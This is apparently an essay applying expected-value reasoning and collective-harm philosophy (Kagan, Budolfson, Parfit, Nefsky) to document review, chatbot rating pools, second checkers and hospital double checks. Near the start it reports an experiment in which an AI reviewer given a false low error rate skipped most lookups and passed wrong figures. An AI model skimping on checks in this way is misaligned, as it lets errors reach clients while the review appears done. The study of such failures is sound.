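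Lijo then gave the reviewer a false track record, stating an error rate of 3% in its instructions when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups out of nine and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when its instructions gave the true rate. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors, based on the time values the reviewer had been using.

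The reviewer missed errors only on lines it had not looked up. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the misses were failures of diligence rather than skill. But skipping the check was the right decision for a reviewer that believed the 3% figure, because 3% is below the break-even rate of 4.5%. An extra instruction to treat track records as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

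Lijo says that the results are not direct evidence about people. They come from one AI model whose instructions stated its costs, and such a reviewer may simply be doing the calculation it was given. The experiment is also a poor test of the claim that better drafts don't lead to fewer errors in the output, because nine lookups are enough to find every error in so short a brief, whereas the formula assumes a search that never quite ends. It does show how much damage a wrong value of *p* can do in an automated pipeline, even when the reviewer reasons well from it.

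### Why a small chance of mattering should count

All of this arithmetic treats a check as worth its expected value. If 2% of drafts contain an error and a short check finds 58% of those, the check changes the brief about once in 86 times. The other 85 checks achieve nothing, so the reviewer might ask why this check should be credited with part of the value of the one that changes the brief.

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have each answered a question of this form about eating meat, in defense of consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on its consequences. Even if the suffering of a factory-farmed chicken outweighs the pleasure of eating it, one shopper's purchase seems to have no effect on how many chickens the industry raises, so a consequentialist apparently can't object to the purchase.

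Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25th sale and doesn't notice the sales in between. Kagan adds a light above the counter that is normally green but flashes yellow after 24 sales. A shopper who sees green can buy a chicken without causing harm, while one who sees yellow knows that her purchase will trigger an order for 25 more. Real shops have no such light, so a shopper knows only that she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of her purchase is an order for one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after each sale.

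If one act in *n* triggers a harm of size *B*, each act carries an expected harm of *B*/*n*, and a person who doesn't know which act is the trigger should weigh that against whatever she gains by acting. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes Singer's version of this argument, which treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds as equal to the certainty of saving ten. It also quotes Norcross, who stresses that a small chance of doing harm doesn't excuse an act when the possible harm is enormous.

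The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls the opposite mistake "rounding to zero" in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021). People treat a tiny chance as no chance, and so ignore an outcome large enough to matter even after they discount it for being unlikely. A reviewer makes this mistake by saying that checking never changes anything when it changes one brief in 86.

The argument has limits. Kagan assumes that we should not do something if its expected outcome is bad, though he notes that most such acts turn out well, as most unchecked briefs do. Hedden shows in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that the argument fails in some cases involving infinities, but these don't include review queues. The argument also applies directly only where some act triggers a noticeable effect. Kagan thinks a further argument covers acts whose effects are too small for anyone to perceive,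 but Nefsky disputes this.

### Budolfson's buffers

Budolfson accepts that a small chance can matter, but he objects that Kagan and the others were not justified in assuming the chance is 1 in *n*.

He describes a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month, an increase of 5,000. By Kagan's reasoning, a buyer should think she has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase, so buying one shirt leads on average to one more being printed. But a buyer who knows the sales history knows that this month's total will almost certainly stay well below 18,000. Her chance of pushing sales past 18,000 is far lower than 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect of her purchase is close to zero.

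The 2,000 or more unsold shirts between normal sales and the tipping point act as a buffer. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have buffers at every stage, such as supermarket meat that passes its date and becomes dog food. These buffers needn't be as large as Richard's, and if shoppers can rely on them, the chance that one purchase affects the farm becomes "nearly infinitesimal". Dividing the total effect by the number of people is legitimate only if we know nothing else about how the system works, and we usually know more.

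Chappell replies, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), that we can be confident of staying clear of a threshold only if other people's behaviour is highly predictable. Richard's sales are that predictable, but meat consumption may not be, especially when social movements are urging people to change their diets. Someone considering giving up chicken for moral reasons should be quite unsure how many others are about to do the same. Chappell grants that this is open to reasonable dispute.

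Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, turn that reply into a calculation. They concede that Kagan's 1 in *n* is wrong in general, then use market data to estimate the effect. By one estimate, if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The average purchase in that million therefore adds about 0.76 of a chicken, and a shopper should expect her own purchase to add a similar amount unless she has some reason to think it unusually unimportant. A million purchases in a week, spread over the country, come to fewer than three per supermarket, so it would be strange if the first had almost no effect and the later ones had a large effect.

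Their second argument assumes that the shopper doesn't know the national total. They calculate that her purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken on average, even if her uncertainty about annual consumption has a standard deviation of only ten million birds out of nearly ten billion. This doesn't apply to Richard's customer, because she knows his sales precisely enough to rule out being near the threshold. For chickens, this seems to me to save most of Kagan's conclusion, but it depends on evidence about markets, and his argument alone could not have established the conclusion.

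### Buffers between the reviewer and the client

If nobody looks at the brief after the analyst, her position is simpler than that of any of these shoppers. When she corrects a wrong figure, the client receives the right one. No stock of spare briefs absorbs the correction, and it has an effect whether or not other analysts correct theirs. Her chance of making a difference is *p* × *d*, and her firm can estimate *p* by auditing a sample of drafts, so she doesn't have to guess that chance by dividing a total among a crowd. Budolfson's objection doesn't apply here, so the expected-value argument is stronger for a sole reviewer than for the shoppers it was written for.

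Budolfson's advice to use everything one knows still applies to her. The 2% error rate is an average over all drafts. Suppose nine drafts in ten are routine, and only 0.5% of them contain an error. The rest involve companies that have restated their accounts, and 15.5% of them contain an error. Spending 4.3 minutes on every draft is then a mistake. She should send out the routine drafts unchecked and spend about 14.5 minutes on each of the others. Her average checking time falls to about a minute and a half per brief, and the share of briefs sent out with an error falls from 0.85% to 0.54%.

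Later filters restore the buffer. Suppose a partner in the firm rereads every brief, catches 90% of the remaining errors and needs thirty minutes to get each one fixed. An error the analyst misses then takes up an average of 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 30 = 87 minutes, instead of 600. Her threshold rises from 0.85% to 5/77, or 6.5%, so at 2% she should not check at all. If the partner catches only half the errors, the threshold is 1.6% and a one-minute check is best at 2%.

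Unlike Richard's unsold shirts, which absorb every small change in demand until sales reach 18,000, the partner's rereading lets through one error in ten, however many there are. Isaacs and colleagues give a parallel from farming, in which shops send their orders by carrier pigeon and only a tenth arrive. The lost orders reduce the effect of one purchase and of a million purchases by the same factor. Similarly, the partner's rereading reduces the number of errors kept from the client by one check and by a whole year's checks by the same factor. If the analyst's checks together still prevent serious losses after the partner's rereading, the expected value of each check is a fair share of their total value.

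If an analyst's partner is certain to find every error, her own check makes no difference beyond the half-hour she saves by catching an error first. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses acts that make no difference because someone else is certain to do the same thing otherwise, as when a chemist refuses a job in weapons research and a rival takes it. The expected difference is then zero, however large the stakes. Chappell's point about predictability also applies here, because the analyst can count on her partner only if she has reason to think the partner's reading won't become less careful.

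Review can also have a buffer like Richard's. Suppose the firm will replace its drafting system if audits find errors in more than 3% of briefs in a month, and the figure has stayed near 1% for a year. One more reported error has almost no chance of getting the system replaced, so an analyst who checks for that purpose is like the T-shirt buyer. But today's client still gets a corrected brief, and that alone can make the check worthwhile.

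### When not checking is correct

Under the expected-value argument, a reviewer should therefore stop treating a small chance as zero and compare it with the time a check would take, but she doesn't have to check everything. If *p* is below the threshold for this kind of draft, or a reliable filter has raised the threshold above *p*, reading the draft against the filings wastes time that she could spend on a brief more likely to be wrong. The second analyst, who sent off the draft after six minutes, may have decided correctly and been unlucky.

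To justify that decision, however, the analyst or her firm needs evidence that *p* is that low, not just a feeling that the drafts are usually fine. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.85%, someone has to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The drafting AI in the experiment made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with the same confidence, if each brief counts as an independent test. That was enough to justify skipping review at the experiment's break-even rate of 4.5%, but it would not be enough at 0.85%. The firm would also have to start counting again if the AI system or the kind of task changed.

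## One rating among thousands, where each contribution is too small to notice

When the analyst corrects a wrong figure, one client reads the right one. A worker who scores chatbot answers from one to five can't point to anyone her score affects, because the developer always combines it with other ratings. To grade a chatbot, developers average many workers' scores and compare the result with a target or with another model's average. To train one, they often show workers two answers and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot until it gives answers the reward model scores highly.

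Suppose 10,000 ratings go into an average, and a worker gives a five, without reading, to an answer that deserves a two. The average rises by 0.0003. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, random variation in which answers the developer sampled would typically move the average by about 0.012, forty times as much.

The same carelessness does far more harm when only a few people rate each answer. Developers often ask three people to label an answer safe or unsafe and keep the majority's label. If each careful worker is right nine times in ten, independently of the others, then two of them disagree on 18% of answers and the third decides. Three careful workers pass 2.8% of unsafe answers as safe. If one of them clicks "safe" without reading, the figure rises to 19%. Her vote often decides the label, so the expected-value argument for checking a brief applies to her directly.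 But that label then joins thousands of others in the training data, and its effect on the chatbot may be as hard to notice as that of a single score.

An average of thousands of ratings can also determine whether a new version is released. Suppose the developer will release it if the average is at least 4.0, and the average from careful workers is equally likely to be anywhere from 3.9 to 4.1. One careless five causes a wrong release only if the careful average is less than 0.0003 below 4.0, a chance of about one in 670. Even then it does little harm, because a version that misses by so little is practically as good as one that passes.

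A hundred careless fives of this kind raise the average by 0.03. The chance of a wrong release is then 15%, and a wrongly released version falls short by 0.015 on average. If harm is proportional to the shortfall, a hundred careless ratings do ten thousand times the expected harm of one, and the hundredth adds about 200 times as much as the first. So this decision gives the worker almost no reason to read if she trusts her colleagues to read carefully, but much more reason if she suspects that many of them are clicking five.

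### Beans, water and electric current

Philosophers have invented cases with no such cut-off, in which the effects add up. One of the earliest is in Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, Glover was examining the common excuse that it would be better if no one did a certain thing, but that it makes no difference if I do.

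A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first week, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits then have moral doubts, so in the second week each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. But the villagers go just as hungry as in the first week.

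Glover answered with a principle of divisibility. When acts add up to a noticeable harm, each one counts as a fraction of that harm, even if nobody could notice that fraction. Each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm of a stolen lunch a hundred times, so he has done as much harm as if he had stolen one whole lunch. Glover did not apply the principle to cases like elections, where a vote that doesn't change the winner adds nothing to the result.

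The principle gives the worker a reason to rate this answer carefully. Suppose 10,000 careless ratings would make a chatbot one point worse for each of a million users, and each contributes equally. One careless rating would make the chatbot a ten-thousandth of a point worse for each user, a total of 100 points across all users.

Parfit's Drops of Water has the same structure, since ten thousand thirsty men share each donor's pint and each man gets only one drop of it. In his Harmless Torturers, each of a thousand torturers at first causes one victim severe pain by turning up an electric current in a thousand tiny steps. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up the current by one step for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

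Parfit presented these cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five mistakes in moral mathematics. One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. In an example Kagan bases on Parfit's, five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. The fifth would be credited with five lives, which could seem to justify helping the group instead of saving a different person, who dies. Another mistake is to consider only the effects of a single act and ignore those of the set it belongs to. The other three are to ignore small chances, small effects and effects that nobody can perceive.

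The last of these is the most disputed. In Drops of Water and the torturers' case, all that is at stake is how people feel. Kagan finds it hard to see how a pain could get worse without feeling worse. More current flows and the victim's nerves may fire faster, but neither is bad in itself. If that is right, Glover's fractions can't be fractions of pain.

Parfit also argued that even if an act harms no one, it may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what puts an act in that set. A torturer can say that turning the dial made no difference, so it wasn't one of the acts that together did harm. The worker can say the same of her careless rating of five. Under Parfit's principle, what the careless workers do together is wrong, but that doesn't yet give her a reason to count this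 rating as part of it.

### Whether one of the steps must be noticeable

Kagan's own solution is to deny that such cases are possible. In his version, one victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels no pain when every switch is off and terrible pain when all are on, but no single switch is supposed to make a difference he can feel.

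Suppose someone asks the victim whether he is in pain, first with no switches on and then after each one is turned on. At first he says no. If no switch made a difference he could feel, he would have to keep saying no, even after the thousandth, when he is in agony. That is absurd, so at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. Nobody knows which, so each torturer has some chance of making the pain noticeably worse. This makes it a rare-trigger case, and expected value can explain why each torturer should leave the switch alone.

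Nefsky made two main objections in a reply to Kagan. First, the victim must answer yes or no about a pain that grows gradually, so the answer might change at a point where the feeling does not. Second, the same reasoning leads to absurd results elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes an ancient puzzle about words with blurred boundaries, such as "heap" and "bald". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into a heap. By this reasoning, no number of grains makes a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, and few people would take it as simple proof that one particular grain creates the heap. Nefsky accused Kagan of "giving a sorites argument as though it were a simple reductio proof".

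This reply blocks Kagan's proof, but it leaves open whether his conclusion is true. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, asks what leading theories of vagueness imply about it. A version of the article in the dissertation *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021) takes the theories one by one:

- On the epistemic view, vague words have sharp boundaries, and we don't know where they are.
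- On three-valued logic, statements about borderline cases are indefinite. There is one boundary where "he is in pain" stops being false, and another where it starts being true.
- On supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Each of these ways draws a line somewhere, so it is true that there is a line, even though no particular place is the right one.

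All three theories imply a sharp boundary between being in pain and not being in pain, which Kagan's argument requires. But Gunnemyr argues that this boundary only marks where the word "pain" applies, and the victim needn't feel any difference when he crosses it. At the 120th switch, the victim might say that he feels something but isn't sure whether to call it pain. If only differences that someone can feel matter morally, crossing the boundary does no morally significant harm.

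Gunnemyr also criticizes other versions of the argument. One version assumes that if a person can't tell A from B, or B from C, he can't tell A from C. That is doubtful, because two differences might each be too small to feel but large enough together. Kagan's claim therefore remains unproved, and a torturer who relies on it doesn't know that any switch is a trigger.

The chatbot worker's case may not depend on the claim. Her careless approval might make the chatbot slightly more likely to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. If one rating raised the chance of this by one in a billion for each answer, and the chatbot gave a hundred million answers a day, it would give one more dangerous answer every ten days on average. A person who took that dose might well notice the harm, even though no test of the chatbot could detect so small a change.

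Those figures are invented, and a developer's later tests and filters could reduce the effect. But they illustrate how a change in a model can be too small to measure and still cause a perceptible harm. An answer either contains the wrong dose or doesn't, so for errors like this the worker's case is closer to buying a chicken than to pouring a pint into the cart. Expected value therefore gives her some reason to read this item. Parfit's cases are a better comparison when she is rating tone or length, because careless scores may make every answer very slightly more long-winded, and perhaps no single score makes any reader more bored.

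### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky has her own solution, which would work even if no step is noticeable. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, she argues that an act can be useful towards an outcome even if it won't make a difference to it, which people in this debate tend to assume is impossible. Many people vote because they think it does something towards getting their candidate elected, but Nefsky doubts that they expect the result to depend on their vote. They have some other idea of making progress, and she thinks they are right.

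On her account, an act can help if it could be part of what causes the outcome and is not superfluous. An act is not superfluous if, when the person acts, the outcome might still happen but might also fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act that way. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, repeats her example of a superfluous act. A driver puts extra money in a parking meter to cover the time after six o'clock, knowing that parking is free by then. An officer sees that the meter is paid and doesn't write a ticket. The payment is part of the reason the driver gets no ticket, but the driver was never in danger of getting one for an unpaid meter.

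The same test can identify useless ratings. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 scores are in, with an average of 4.6, and the only question is whether the final average will reach 4.0. Even if every remaining worker gave a one, the average would fall only to 4.56. A careful rating is now as unnecessary to that decision as the driver's coins. Earlier, when the result was still open and might have gone wrong for lack of careful ratings, reading the answer could help. The worker therefore had a reason to read it, even if she was sure that the average would round to the same figure whatever she did.

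Fanciullo thinks Nefsky's account gives the wrong result when machines replace the other people. In one variation on Drops of Water, a single machine will add either 9,999 pints to the cart or none. Adding your pint seems pointless. Yet the men may stay thirsty partly because the cart contains too little water, so the account seems to imply that you have a reason to add it. Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so there is no shortage of *acts* of pouring. Fanciullo responds by imagining 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to add a pint as each of the original donors was. He argues that it would be strange if you had a good reason to pour when the others were people but none when they were machines.

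These machines are less fanciful in a pool of ratings, because developers now use AI models as raters too. If one model supplies the other 9,999 ratings and makes the same mistake every time, the worker can't correct it by reading carefully. If many different raters make independent mistakes, the total could be almost anything, and it hardly seems to matter whether those raters are people. Intuitions about Fanciullo's two cases may therefore depend on whether the total could end up close to the point where one more contribution makes a difference. That would fit the explanation based on expected value better than the one based on helping, although it would not explain why anyone should pour when no such point exists.

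Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that Nefsky's own solution, helping, fails the tests she applies to other solutions. Nefsky objects that expected value can yield a reason so weak that a minor inconvenience outweighs it. But she accepts that a reason to help also weakens as the contribution shrinks, and she thinks it plausibly weakens when the outcome is nearly settled. Asker points out that in large, complicated cases, other factors may decide the outcome. A developer can improve a chatbot with expert-written examples or filters, whatever the raters do. A rater's reason to help then comes from a small chance of making a small contribution, and two minutes of her time might outweigh it.

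Asker's other main objection is that Nefsky never specifies what kind of act has to be in short supply. If the relevant act is pouring in exactly a pint, someone who pours in nine-tenths of a pint is doing something else. If it is pouring in any water at all, a person who adds one drop has done it. Yet the men would stay thirsty if everyone added just a drop. The same problem arises for ratings, because the worker could skim an answer for five seconds, read it through, or look up every factual claim. If any rating based on some reading counts as careful, then so does one based on a five-second skim.

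Asker concedes that the problem shrinks if the reason gets stronger as the contribution gets larger. That is probably enough for the worker, who can compare the benefit of more care with the time it takes, as the analyst did when deciding how long to read. The objection about weight is more serious, because she can't tell from "this could help" whether reading this answer is worth two minutes. Asker suggests that different kinds of cases may need different solutions, and allows that helping may work best in simpler ones, where individual contributions largely determine the outcome.

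### This rating, or enough ratings

Nefsky argues that our obligations in these cases are imperfect, a term from Kant, so a person doesn't have to help at every opportunity. Someone who cares about the climate should avoid driving and flying "enough of the time", and it is usually a mistake to ask whether one particular drive was wrong. We can judge whether they have met the obligation only by looking at their choices over time.

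Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, supports this view by comparing two drivers. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for pleasure most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, almost always walks, cycles or takes public transport, and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips can produce exactly as much carbon dioxide as one of Lavish's, and each woman can get the same benefit from it. Judged by expected value, the two trips must then be equally right or wrong. If Lavish's drive is wrong, so is Green's, which seems too strict. If both are permissible, expected value gives no grounds for objecting to Lavish's way of life.

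Two workers could differ in the same way if one skims nearly every answer and the other skims only one. In the release decision described earlier, expected value can sometimes distinguish them, because each careless rating does more harm when there are already more of them. If the first worker supplies most of the pool, her hundredth careless rating of five does much more harm than the second worker's only one in a pool of careful ratings. But if both rate for the same large pool, which already contains a thousand other careless ratings, one more does about the same harm whoever gives it. Nefsky's dilemma then applies, and an obligation to be careful enough of the time seems to fit our judgment of the two workers better.

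That obligation gives the worker a reason to rate enough answers carefully, but no particular reason to start with this one. The developer can help by deciding how much error it will accept, because without a limit she can always tell herself that she will read the next answer. If the developer can tolerate an average that is 0.03 too high, and a careless rating adds at most three points to a score, then up to 1% of the ratings can be careless. A worker with 500 answers could skim five. She should skim answers where a mistake would matter little, such as small talk, and read the ones about medicine.

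When three people label each answer, by contrast, checking a large enough share of the answers is too weak a standard. Even if a worker has read 495 answers properly, clicking "safe" on the next unsafe one without looking makes it nearly seven times as likely to pass. So the more people rate each item, the less reason a worker has to check any particular one, and the more her obligation concerns her work as a whole.

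### When a real contribution feels pointless

A worker may also stop reading because her contribution feels tiny, regardless of its actual effect. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues studied a similar reaction to requests for help in their 1997 paper, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. They asked people to judge aid that would save 4,500 refugees by giving them clean water. People valued the aid more if the camp held 11,000 refugees than if it held 250,000. The 4,500 made up 41% of the smaller camp but less than 2% of the larger one.

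Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found a similar effect with real money in 2007. They paid people five dollars for completing a survey and let them give some of it to a charity. People who read about one hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average. Those who also read statistics on millions of hungry people gave $1.43.

In experiments by Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), people felt less good about helping a child when they were also aware of children they couldn't help. The researchers call this discouragement "pseudoinefficacy" and argue that it is irrational, because the other children's need doesn't reduce the good that the donor can do. Bad feelings may not be the whole explanation, however. Small and colleagues thought that statistics lead people to think analytically, which weakens their sympathy for an individual child.

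None of these people were rating chatbot answers, and a bored worker differs from a saddened donor. But the refugee study distinguishes the size of an effect from its share of the total, which the worker could easily confuse. If one careful rating prevents a dangerous answer, it does so whether the pool contains ten thousand ratings or a million, though it will feel less worthwhile in the larger pool. In practice, each rating usually does have less effect in a larger pool, so the feeling isn't entirely wrong.

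A developer that collects three labels for each answer could test how much feeling insignificant affects workers' care. It could tell some workers that each label they give is one of 30,000 in the project, and tell others that it is one of three for that answer. Both statements would be true of every label, and the work and its effects would be identical. If the first group missed more known errors hidden among the answers, the description alone would have made them less careful.

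## The second checker, whose item someone else has already approved

A worker whose score is combined with thousands of others may doubt that it has any effect. Someone checking an item that a colleague or a machine has already approved accepts that a check can stop an error, but thinks the first check has probably done so.

Organisations add a second check because they expect it to catch most of the errors the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, independently of each other, only 1% get past both. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, more than the 10% that one careful checker would miss. If only the second relaxes, they miss 4%. Two equally relaxed checkers beat one careful checker only if each misses less than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 10%.

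The 1% figure also depends on the two checkers missing different errors. Suppose no checker can find one error in twenty because the file lacks the document that would reveal it. Two checkers who each miss 10% of all errors then miss 5.3% together. The second check finds less than half of what the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths.

### Two reviewers who each reason correctly

A second checker may be right to relax. In the benefits office, the first reading costs €4 and finds 60% of the errors, which prevents an expected loss of €6. A second reading also costs €4 but prevents an expected loss of only €2.40, because 40% of the errors remain. It would be worth doing if a wrong refusal cost more than about €3,300 instead of €2,000, or if the first caseworker found fewer than a third of the errors.

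The problem arises when neither caseworker can tell whether the other has read the file. Suppose both receive the same draft, and each reads it only if she expects to save the office more than her time costs. She should then read if she is sure her colleague won't, but not if she is sure he will. If both follow the same strategy, the only stable one is to read five files in nine, picked at random. Each then finds a third of the errors, leaving enough that the other's reading saves an expected €4 per file, exactly what the time costs.

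Together, the two caseworkers miss 44% of the errors. One caseworker who read every file would miss 40%, with a tenth fewer readings. With these figures, two people who care about the outcome and calculate correctly do worse than one person who reads everything. The office should have one of them read every file and assign the other to different work.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

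Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because they share it with a team. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for it in people who inspected items after a robot had. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image stayed blurred except in a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of a board each student had uncovered.

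Some students worked alone. The others saw red marks around defects that a robot arm in the same room had supposedly found, and had to find any it had missed. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had prepared the marks in advance. They marked every defect on the first 240 boards but left 5 of the 24 defects on the last 80 unmarked.

Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3. The miss rates were about 15% and 34%. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each board, took about the same time and reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working after the robot looked at defects without taking them in. If so, a manager who tracked time spent or pages opened would not notice the problem.

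The evidence is thin, though. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the robot made people more careful. On the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The robot's partners had also just seen it mark 72 out of 72 defects. By Laplace's rule, they could estimate a 1 in 74 chance that it would miss the next one, but it missed about 1 in 5 on the last 80 boards. The students working alone had a new defect to find on about every fourth board, while the robot's partners may have become less alert because they had found nothing for an hour. Someone working alone could also become less alert for that reason if errors were rare enough.

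Even so, the robot's marks and the student's search together missed only about 1.7 of the 96 defects, or 2%, assuming nobody removed a correct mark. Students working alone missed about 20%. The loss of attention roughly doubled the pair's misses, but the robot's marks, which covered 95% of the defects, prevented many more.

### What the second checker knows about the first

A second checker can hardly rely on the first one's findings if she can't see them. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. Only one image in ten contained an E. In the first experiment, some participants believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but neither partner would see the other's marks. Cymek later combined their results into pairs.

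Participants who thought they had a partner searched as long and as widely as those working alone. The pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for a single person. Two people working independently would have found about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs also raised more false alarms, with three per pair over the 320 images compared with 1.6 for one person.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks. They searched for significantly less time and raised fewer false alarms. Even so, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

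Earlier research that Cymek reviews suggests that second checkers adjust to how reliable the first checker is. Second readers spent less time on a document and missed more errors when someone highly reliable had already checked it, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In another study, telling second inspectors that their partner was very experienced made no difference to how many flaws they found in images of a copper component, though they could see that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws.

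Checking less when a partner is reliable is roughly right under the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *k*, because fewer errors remain. But people can end up checking too little. In one chemical plant simulation, pairs who monitored an automated system at the same time each checked so much less that, together, they verified no more of its decisions than a person working alone.

It is harder to say how carefully people check items that an AI reviewer has already approved. Anthropic's testers didn't know about the automatic classifier, so reliance on it can't explain why they approved nearly everything it missed. A company could test for reliance by telling only some of its reviewers that an AI system had already approved an item, then comparing how many of the AI's mistaken approvals each group caught.

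### When the harm seems certain anyway

These participants had little reason to think that relaxing would hurt anyone. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people also act on the thought "it won't depend on me" when the harm is obvious. The numbers here come from an earlier working paper by Falk and Szech (2017) with the same title.

In an experiment, 124 people could each take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. Of these, 46% took the money. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight. Each group was responsible for eight mice, all of which would die if even one member took the money. In the groups, 58.6% of people took it, and every mouse died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

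Given how people chose, the chance that all seven other members would refuse the money was about 1 in 480, so refusing saved a sixtieth of a mouse on average. Participants' own estimates of this chance strongly predicted what they did. Of the 17 who expected nobody else in their group to take the money, only one took it. Among those who thought they had no chance of being pivotal, about 18% still refused, perhaps because they thought it wrong to agree to the killing whatever the others did.

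In a second experiment, people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In some groups of eight, they chose in turn, and one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation. Once someone had destroyed it, 94.8% of those who chose later kept the money, compared with 32.2% of those who chose while it was still intact. When participants in groups repeated the choice after learning their group's result, selfish choices rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, but they hardly changed among people who had decided alone.

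In the mouse groups, one bad choice was enough to cause the harm, so each person's choice mattered more if the others behaved well. A double check works the opposite way, because one good check is enough to prevent the harm, so a careful colleague makes the second check matter less. The reviewer who relaxes also expects the applicant to be fine, whereas the people who took the €10 knew they were agreeing to a killing. These experiments show that many people act on their beliefs about being pivotal even when a life is at stake, but they don't measure how often reviewers do the same.

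### Double checks of medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks. Only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

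*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, gives some of the reasons second checkers don't check carefully. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the units lacked the staff and time for independent checks, and the observers judged the process "performative at best". Some nurses also thought the second check unnecessary for familiar medicines. One said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today" about a patient's dose that had not changed for three shifts.

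That argument covers only part of what can go wrong. If the prescription was right on Wednesday, it is probably still right. But a nurse draws up a new dose each time, and she can pick the wrong strength today even if Wednesday's was right. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted hazards, participants carried out a median of only one of the seven steps of a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which only 48% did.

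Other studies are more favourable to double checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked the medicine than when one person had checked it. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, double checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of an omitted dose. Neither study assigned the checks at random, so wards or prescriptions with double checks may have differed in other ways. The second study cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double checks lead to fewer errors than single ones.

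The hospital evidence therefore shows more clearly how nurses carry out second checks than whether those checks benefit patients. In a hospital, two nurses can sign for nearly every medicine while the second nurse almost never checks it independently.

### Reasons that don't depend on this item

The second caseworker's reading would cost €4 and prevent €2.40 of loss, so expected value gives the caseworker no reason to read. Several philosophers think people can have other kinds of reasons.

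Parfit's principle is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. It works best when each act would have been enough to cause the harm by itself. Nefsky describes two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot would kill him. Each shooter can say that the victim would have died anyway, but together they killed him. An approval process has this structure if either of two managers can release a payment. If both approve a fraudulent payment without reading it, neither could have stopped it alone, and Parfit's principle explains why both did wrong.

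Most double checks, however, require both approvals. Suppose two caseworkers approve a wrong refusal without reading the file. Each made a difference, because if she had read it, she would have noticed the error and the family would have received its money. If one of them does read the file and catches the error, the two together do no harm, so the principle doesn't apply. The principle therefore rarely adds a reason for the second checker to look.

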